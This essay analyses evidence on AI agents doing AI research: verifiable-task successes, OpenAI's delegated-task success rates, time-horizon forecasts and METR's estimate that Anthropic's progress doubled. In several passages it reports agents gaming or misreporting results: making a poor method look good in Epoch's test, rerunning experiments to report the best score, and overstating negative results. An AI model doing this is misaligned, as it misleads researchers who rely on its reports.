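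*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes another success, in which an AI system improved on the best human versions of TriMul by more than 15%. TriMul is a piece of GPU code that forms part of the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The expert engineers who had set the task thought the result was genuine and said the AI's strategy resembled that of the best human entries "but executed better".

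Anthropic has had some success using AI agents for research on AI safety. In April 2026 it described a team of agents that worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for the problem of how people could supervise AI more capable than they are. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did better than humans had in a limited comparison. Attempts were scored by the trained model's performance, so here too a program could judge them.

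Results are easiest to check in mathematics, where AI models made discoveries in 2026. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and can test many mathematical constructions directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, used language models to propose programs, tested each one automatically and built on the best. The AlphaEvolve paper reported improvements on both mathematical and computing problems. But an expert still has to read a proof written in ordinary prose, and a theorem can be uninteresting even if its proof is valid.

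These successes may give too favourable a picture. METR (2026) warns that people mostly report the successes of AI research, which makes it hard to generalise from them. It also warns that the training data of the agents in the speedrun may already contain the relevant ideas. If so, the speedrun would still be faster, but the result would be weaker evidence that agents can come up with something new.

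### Cheap checks, clear targets and many attempts

In all the successes, an attempt takes little effort to check, the target is clear, and the agent can try many times. The table compares several kinds of research by what it takes to check one attempt.

| Research task | Checking one attempt | How AI has done |
|---|---|---|
| Improving GPU code | Run it, time it and compare the output | More than 15% better than the best human version |
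| Training a small model in fewer steps | A training run of about 1.4 GPU-hours | 2% fewer steps than the human record |
| Inventing a training method | Automatic scoring of training runs, with noisy results | 15% of the human improvement, at similar training time |
| Finding out what a new enzyme does | Laboratory experiments | A promising pattern, but no known function |
| Answering an open research question | Days of an expert's time | Two papers, both rejected |

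Easy checking matters so much because it lets an agent succeed even when most of its ideas are bad. Suppose one idea in a thousand improves on the record. An agent that can test 10,000 ideas is almost certain to find an improvement. If each test takes ten GPU-hours, an agent with 3,000 GPU-hours can run only 300 tests, and its chance of finding an improvement falls to about 26%. If each test takes days of an expert's time, the agent can run only a few and will almost certainly fail, even though its ideas are no worse.

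Epoch's test doesn't fit this explanation very well. It had a clear target, automatic scoring and a large budget, and the agents still failed. Part of the reason may be that ideas were still hard to check, because the scores were noisy and an agent needed several runs to learn whether an idea had worked. But the agents also spent some of their runs making a poor method look good, which we wouldn't expect if they had many promising ideas and too few GPU-hours to test them.

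A better explanation is that the tasks also differ in how new an idea they require. The speedrun agents could advance by adjusting things that people had already invented. The largest gains in that contest have come from people with deeper ideas. Muon, an optimizer from original human research in 2024, cut the training time by 21%. The agents' 2% isn't entirely comparable, because it measures training steps rather than time, and Muon arrived when there was more left to improve. But the TriMul engineers similarly observed that the AI had carried out a familiar strategy unusually well.

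A much larger experiment supports this. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, mostly on AI research. People chose the broad themes and the agents chose everything else. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour, clarity and how well their claims matched their evidence. But only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 89% of the human papers. Language models supplied at least some of the ratings, and they may judge novelty no better than they judge research. The agents also tended to overlook errors in their code and to overstate negative results, as the TabPFN agent did when it failed to find a signal.

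Even a rate of 20% could be valuable if good work were easy to recognise. If that rate held for all 936 studies, about 187 would contain something new, which is more than most research groups produce in years. But somebody would have to find those 187 and work out which were also correct and important. Running the agents' code would help, since in the same experiment it exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

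Agents have also succeeded without a program to score each step. In an earlier study by many of the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app this way. The app didn't require inventing anything, which again suggests that the need for new ideas matters separately from the difficulty of checking results. Repeating Epoch's test with ten times the GPU-hours would help show which matters more. If the agents then matched SDPO, they had mainly been short of attempts. If they instead found more small adjustments and reran them for better scores, more computing power alone would not be enough.

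How much these limitations slow AI progress depends on how much of that progress requires open-ended research. Companies already use agents to make their existing systems faster and cheaper, work in which each gain is easy to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the shadow-evaluation team, predicts quick progress on such tasks but doubts that it will lead to an explosion. The history of Muon gives some reason to doubt that open-ended research is so separate from the search for measurable gains. Muon came out of a contest with a clear target and results that were easy to check, and METR notes that developers have since used it to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2. If an agent found something comparable in the same contest, that would be good evidence that searching for measurable gains can also produce deep ideas.

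## Task length on tests, task length in real work, and what the difference does to a forecast

Researchers at AI companies mostly give agents jobs smaller than a whole research question, such as watching a training run or writing the code for a comparison. How often agents finish these jobs is some of the best evidence on whether the time horizons METR measures on tests also hold in real work. The figures OpenAI published for its own researchers on 18 November 2026 suggest much shorter horizons than the tests do. People disagree about why, whether the difference is growing, and how much it should change a forecast.

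### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI grouped research tasks by how long a person would need for them, then estimated how often agents completed them on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Real work has no answer key, so someone or something has to judge whether each task succeeded. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI agent had made this judgment for an earlier set of figures, and that the human times were estimates. OpenAI left out tasks whose true outcome it couldn't determine. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 have no clear outcome, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear tasks are probably also more open-ended, so if OpenAI used the same method in November, its figures may overstate how often the agents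 succeed.

The rates also vary widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The rate for launching training runs is 35%, and iXBT reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. TechRadar gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

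This spread matters because the mix of tasks may have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from what researchers chose to delegate. Suppose that agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks they are worst at. A team that delegates only those coding tasks will see a 25% success rate. If it then switches to delegating 39% monitoring tasks and 61% coding tasks, its success rate will rise to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved.

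There are signs of such a change. OpenAI's September report found notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But it also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would lower the average. A shift in the mix would have to be about as drastic as the one in the example to explain the whole rise, so agents very likely did get better, though it is hard to say by how much.

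The figures also exclude work that researchers did not delegate to agents. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output in August, so the success rate on delegated tasks is weak evidence of how well agents would choose the tasks themselves.

### Two trends from four numbers

A rough curve through these four rates shows how people can draw opposite conclusions from them. The calculation is not OpenAI's. Rearranging METR's logistic curve gives the odds of success on a task of length t:

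p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5.7 hours. In March the odds of success were 0.23/0.77, or 0.30, at 2.8 hours, and 0.13/0.87, or 0.15, at 5.7 hours. Doubling the length halved the odds, so b is about 1, and h comes to about 51 minutes. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a b of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 133 minutes.

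The 80% horizon is, as before, h divided by 4^(1/b). For March that is 51 minutes divided by 4, or about 13 minutes. For October it is 133 minutes divided by 8.1, or about 16 minutes.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the recent trend on tests. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, and at that rate would take about 19 months to double. People who expect fast progress can cite the first figure, and people who expect slow progress can cite the second. Agents got much better at tasks they had usually failed, but on this curve the length of task that a researcher could hand over with some confidence hardly changed.

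The slow trend is much less reliable than the fast one because the calculation includes no observations of sixteen-minute tasks. The 80% horizons come from extending a curve, drawn through tasks of two to eight hours, down to tasks of about that length, so small errors in the measured success rates cause large errors in the 80% horizons. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would be nearly the same, at 141 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. If it had been 38%, the 80% horizon would be about six and a half minutes.

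The shape of the curve matters as much. The flexible curve that Hamilton fitted to METR's data can also pass exactly through both points in each month, but it gives quite a different history.

| Curve | Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Logistic | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Hamilton's | 50% | 35 minutes | 131 minutes | 3.7 months |
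| Hamilton's | 80% | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.3 months |

On Hamilton's curve, the 80% horizon tripled, and the slow trend disappears. Both curves put the October 80% horizon at only about 10 to 16 minutes, but their March estimates differ, and so do their growth rates. Success rates on short tasks would show which curve fits better. The logistic curve implies that agents finished about 83% of ten-minute tasks in March, while Hamilton's implies about 68%.

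### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam's case that test-based forecasts are wrong rests mainly on the 80% horizon. He compares OpenAI's data and internal Google figures from the Gemini 4 Argon model card with the horizons expected from tests. METR has not measured all the models, so he estimates METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

At 80% success, the test-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares the internal horizons with AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman within a few years. The scenario's horizon is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

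He makes a second comparison using the most capable models available on 1 September. Their test-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. Those horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. The OpenAI figure falls between the two curves above, which is mildly reassuring about both, though the figure and both curves probably depend on the same underlying records.

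For judging how well test scores carry over to work, 33 is a fairer number than 133. If Naam used the same 12 minutes in both comparisons, the test-based estimate for the models that OpenAI's researchers were actually using was about 6.6 hours. The 133 figure is about four times larger because it compares those researchers' results with a better model than the ones they were using.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He says that from June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is plausible, but estimates of the 80% horizon's growth depend heavily on the choice of curve, and two reasonable curves gave 19 months and 4.3 months. His claim that the gap is large is better supported, because even the most favourable calculation above puts the 80% horizon at under half an hour.

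### Could the gap be an illusion?

Naam lists three possible objections: the capability index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks in the data may be impossible.

Converting the index to a time horizon adds error. An estimate of 26.7 hours is close to the length of the hardest tasks in METR's earlier set, where METR had very little data. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. It argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better, since a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. If so, we shouldn't read a ratio of 33 as "33 times less capable". Still, the conversion error would have to be very large to remove the gap. If the true test horizon were a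 third of Naam's estimate, an eleven-fold difference would remain.

Anthropic's lead explains less of the gap, because the 33-fold ratio already compares OpenAI's models with their own estimated scores. Anthropic's agents could still be better at real work than their scores suggest. The company says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but Infobae explains that "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The 26% can't be converted into a horizon, because it is a share of the work and not a success rate on tasks of a given length. Naam has some reason to complain that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

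Impossible tasks could make a large difference to these estimates. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or give instructions too vague for anyone to follow. METR can remove such tasks from a test, but they are part of ordinary work. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible. On the rest, the October success rates would be 54% and 41% instead of 46% and 35%, and the 80% horizon estimated from the logistic curve would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be about 44 minutes. These corrections would shrink the gap by a factor of two or three. An 80% threshold may also be a harsh standard for real work, because even a perfect agent would only just reach it if a fifth of the tasks were impossible.

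The human times may also not be comparable. METR's testers were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's estimates may reflect how long a researcher who knows the company's code would take. If newcomers took three times as long as insiders, a one-hour task on OpenAI's scale would be a three-hour task on METR's. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this for OpenAI, but a factor of three here and a factor of two for impossible tasks would together reduce a 33-fold gap to about 5.5-fold.

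Some gap probably remains after such corrections, because benchmarks leave out so much of ordinary work. But Witkin seems to go too far in saying that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. OpenAI's agents improved on real tasks over the same months in which models improved on tests, as we'd expect if the tests measured something relevant on the wrong scale.

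### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

On 20 November, two days after OpenAI's report, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title is the main conclusion, and the update adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set, and others that are more open-ended.

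According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

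These results suggest one cause of the gap. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take months to appear. Tests contain a lot of easily checked work and less of the hard-to-judge work that fills a researcher's week, so we expect test scores to overstate how useful models are in research.

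But models are improving at judgment too. METR rated the best models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Apparently a design can narrowly meet METR's standard and still not be one its staff would use. Two ratings a year apart can't show how fast models are improving, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

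METR's update supports Naam's claim that a gap exists and gives a reason for the gap, but doesn't show whether it is growing. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and *MIT Technology Review* found that people disagree about what this means.

### From a gap to a date

The delay a gap adds to a forecast depends on whether the gap stays the same. If real horizons are always a thirty-third of test horizons, they follow the same trend but reach each level about five doublings later. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace on tests, real work lags by about 20 months. If they double every seven months, METR's estimate in 2025, the lag is nearly three years. The corrections above reduce the gap to a factor of five and a half, which would mean a lag of only about ten months at the four-month pace.

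*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, made a similar point. It forecast that in under a decade agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, and held that this would be true even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at METR's original pace. An error of that size matters little when the forecast is a decade out, but a great deal to someone who expects the same milestone next year.

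A growing gap causes larger forecast errors than a constant one. If the test horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 1/4 of a doubling a month. If the gap doubles every eight months, we subtract 1/8, so real horizons double only every eight months. If the gap instead halves every eight months, we add 1/8, and real horizons double about every 2.7 months.

Suppose we want to know when an agent will have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Starting from the logistic curve's 16 minutes in October 2026, the agent's horizon must grow 600-fold, which is 9.2 doublings.

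| What happens after October 2026 | Wait | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| There is no gap, and the test horizon (33 × 16 minutes) doubles every 4 months | 17 months | March 2028 |
| The gap halves every 8 months | 25 months | November 2028 |
| The gap stays at 33 | 37 months | November 2029 |
| The gap grows, so that the real 80% horizon doubles every 19 months | about 175 months | May 2041 |
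| Agents reach a ceiling below 80% on long tasks | no end | never |

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because seven months of data are too little to support a trend extended over fourteen years. But they show how much the disagreement depends on whether the gap grows. A constant 33-fold gap delays the date by less than two years compared with no gap, while the growing gap delays it by a further eleven years or more. An argument for much later dates therefore depends more on the gap's growth than on its size, and the evidence for growth is the weakest.

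The required success rate matters almost as much. If a 50% chance of completing the month-long task is enough, and the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months from 133 minutes, the forecast date is May 2029, twelve years earlier than the slow 80% trend gives.

We can't tell from a single average whether growth is merely slow or will hit a ceiling. If agents keep getting better at monitoring but remain stuck at 25% on some other essential kind of work, the average will rise for a while and then stop. The rates for each kind of work are more informative. Steady gains on the kinds where agents do worst, such as writing the code that runs finished models, would be good evidence against a ceiling.

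Even a forecaster who fully accepts the tests has reason to be unsure of the date, because the pace of progress on them may change too. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (doubling about every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. With the gap held at 33, a return to doubling every 7.6 months would move the forecast for the month-long task from late 2029 to the second half of 2032.

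### Benchmarks and gaps

AI 2027 forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning a system that could do all the programming in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. One of its methods, "benchmarks and gaps", tried to account for the difference between beating a benchmark and doing the job.

They first estimated when agents would match the best humans on RE-Bench. They then listed what such an agent would still lack. It would need to handle longer tasks and larger bodies of code, to work without ready-made feedback, to manage several projects at once, to learn skills specific to an AI company, and to do all this cheaply and quickly. They estimated how long developers would take to close each gap and added the times together. Leaving out some refinements, the forecast is

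date = date of matching humans on the benchmark + g₁/v₁ + g₂/v₂ + …

where each g is the time a gap would take to close at today's pace of research, and each v is how many times faster research is going by then because of AI's help. Suppose that there are three gaps of 6, 8 and 10 months. At today's pace they take two years. If research runs at normal speed for the first, 1.5 times normal for the second and twice normal for the third, they take about 16 months.

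The method is valuable because it makes people state what a benchmark leaves out. Readers who take the date of human-level AI directly from the trend on a test are in effect assuming that every gap is zero. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that many had done this with METR's first chart, taking it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. According to the essay, the study provided little evidence about that, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

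The main weakness of AI 2027's forecasts is that the sizes of the gaps were mostly the forecasters' own judgments. Critics also attacked the growth assumptions. In 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the data gave little reason to assume that each doubling of time horizons would take less time than the last, rather than the same time, though the choice strongly affected the forecast dates. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and later replaced the model.

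Adding the gaps together can also overstate the time needed to close them. Three six-month gaps take 18 months if developers work on them one after another, but only six if the same new training method closes all three. The total can instead be too low, because a list includes only the gaps that somebody has thought of. In 2025, a forecaster could easily have left out agents' tendency to rerun an experiment and report the best result.

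With OpenAI's data, forecasters can partly avoid guessing the size of each gap separately. A measured ratio between test horizons and working horizons includes every gap that affects delegated tasks, even those nobody thought to list. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold ratio means a total delay of about 20 months. This total leaves out the differences between the tasks researchers delegate and the ones they keep, which may well account for more of the delay. A forecaster who also adds a separate allowance for longer tasks will count some of the delay twice.

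### Forecasts that were too slow and forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of AI benchmark results have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about several AI milestones. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge.

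Forecasters who work with the data every day have made the same mistake. In January 2026, the best model on METR's chart had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

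The new measurement gave Cotra good reason to raise her forecast, but it hardly showed that the old one was wrong. Going from five hours to twelve is about one and a quarter doublings, so only one more was needed to reach her median, with ten months left. METR's confidence interval for that model was wide, and the true value might have been barely above five hours or already well above her 80th percentile. Cotra herself doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

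AI 2027 erred in the other direction, at least at first. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that the progress they could measure was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. Naam's harsher comparison puts the scenario's 80% horizons at more than a hundred times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

Yet by a different measure, AI 2027's timeline now looks too slow. METR concluded in November that AI had helped make Anthropic's progress nearly twice as fast as before, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that the finding surprised METR's team, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

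AI 2027 treated agents' ability to complete long tasks reliably as the route to faster research. If the two are less closely connected than that, the scenario can be too fast about one and too slow about the other. OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes, yet its researchers would give up 40% of their team to keep them. If Anthropic's agents are similar, a company can gain a lot of speed from agents that often fail, provided that its researchers can catch the failures easily. A forecast of when agents will reliably finish month-long projects is then a poor guide to when research will speed up, and an error about the first doesn't necessarily mean an error about the second.

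## From faster work to faster progress

A team that does its daily work faster won't necessarily get results faster by the same factor. Ordinary software development is a good place to measure how much of the speedup is lost, because researchers can count both the code people write and the programs they finish.

### More code, but how much more software?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistake still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from people estimating their own gains.

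METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why its results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time the tasks of people who ran several agents at once.

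The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers out of ten and does nothing for the other five, so the true average saving is 25%. If four of the five who benefit refuse to take part, the trial will measure a saving of about 8%.

Surveys can include people who won't give up their AI tools, but they bring back the problem of self-assessment. METR (2026) calls surveys flawed but useful, and thinks their worst flaw is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Its survey on AI at work asked about speed and value separately. Someone who makes ten charts in the time two used to take is working five times as fast, but if readers needed only two, the work is worth little more than before.

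Counting output doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. He et al. (July 2026) found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, were at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Some of the extra code may be padding, and someone still has to decide what to build, review it and judge when it is ready. Downloads are limited instead by users' attention. If twice as many apps compete for the same people, the average app gets half as many downloads, however good it is. This limit matters less for AI research, because an AI company that finds a better training method can use it without anyone else adopting it. But the loss between code and finished work affects AI companies as much as anyone else.

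Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company's eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, though it adds that the company doesn't reward people for writing more lines. As a very crude comparison, if each doubling of Anthropic's code brought the same proportional rise in finished work as in the study by Demirer and colleagues, eight times the code would bring about 1.7 times the finished work. Kwa gets a figure above two by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Neither calculation shows whether the models themselves are improving faster.

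### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to find that out directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

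The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking everything into account, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

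METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by scaling up its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) any faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If progress runs at twice the old rate, the increase equals the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI, progress would still run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

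People still direct the work. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. One researcher, quoted by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, credited very promising discoveries to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Here, agents succeed through many attempts that each take little effort, and a person recognises the good ones.

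By Anthropic's own index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in the models' judgment could affect both the work and its measurement. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes, extrapolates from the index that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first 26% was, but people usually hand over the easiest work first.

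Staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Being twelve times as productive is an enormous claim if we take it literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even with a fourfold gain, the company would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a gain that large at the time.

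When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it was also sceptical of a staff survey, which it said gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The informal polls may share these faults. People may also answer with the tasks that AI has transformed in mind, and forget the time they spent waiting for experiments.

### How much of this can outsiders check?

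Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other companies go faster too. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it is close to doubling its pace of progress with AI.

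Both have a point. A list of the techniques that work would be valuable to competitors, but a lot of what outsiders need, such as success rates by type of task, would reveal much less. OpenAI has published such figures.

The public evidence consists largely of the AECI scores, which people have interpreted differently. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports Ord's estimate that, after allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Todd raised the same possibility about Mythos earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size of its models at that rate.

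A one-time jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 5 more. Progress that year seems 1.5 times as fast, but the next year the index rises by only 10 points again. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule out this possibility, because compute can follow its usual trend over several years and still jump with one model.

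The models that came after Mythos are better evidence, because they should have improved at the old pace if Mythos was a one-off jump. Mowshowitz grants that a single jump could explain the public models, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, and including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Three models is a small sample, though, and they may have much in common.

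Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the true earlier rate of progress was 30% higher than the scores implied, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

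Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the scores. This is a fair account of how METR reasoned, and it gives outsiders some reason to lean towards METR's estimate, but no way to check it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli provided a more useful test when he tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result and came away convinced.

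The index also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani list this among METR's own caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR also has evidence that AECI sometimes understates real progress. For example, mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has recently helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

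Whether the figure is above or below two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but METR got 1.97 from its private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

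Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings in November 2026. One of its filings said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a later one, according to Rodriguez, said that it had. A company about to sell shares might like investors to think that it is speeding up. But in August Anthropic had reported the lower figure, so it did not have to say that it had met the threshold. With a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, so it would be safer to prepare the precautions well before the central estimate reaches 2.

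### How can people be twelve times faster and progress only twice as fast?

A twelvefold gain for the staff and a doubling for the company could both be roughly right. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same reasoning applies to any work done in sequence. If a share f of the work goes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

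S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If 55% of the work goes 12 times faster, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about 0.496 of the original, so the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the other 45% would still take as long as before, and the work as a whole would go only about 2.2 times as fast (1/0.45).

The same formula gives the share that matches each speed in METR's range.

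| Share of the work that AI makes 12 times faster | Speed of the whole | Speed if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 55% | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 73% | 3.0 times | 3.7 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |

On this account, making AI faster at what it already does adds little to overall speed. When the gain reported by staff doubled from sixfold to twelvefold, overall speed would have risen by about 9%, from 1.85 to 2.02 times the speed without AI. Extending the twelvefold gain from 55% of the work to 65% would raise overall speed by about 23%. So a forecaster should pay more attention to which kinds of work AI has begun to help with than to how fast it has become at writing code.

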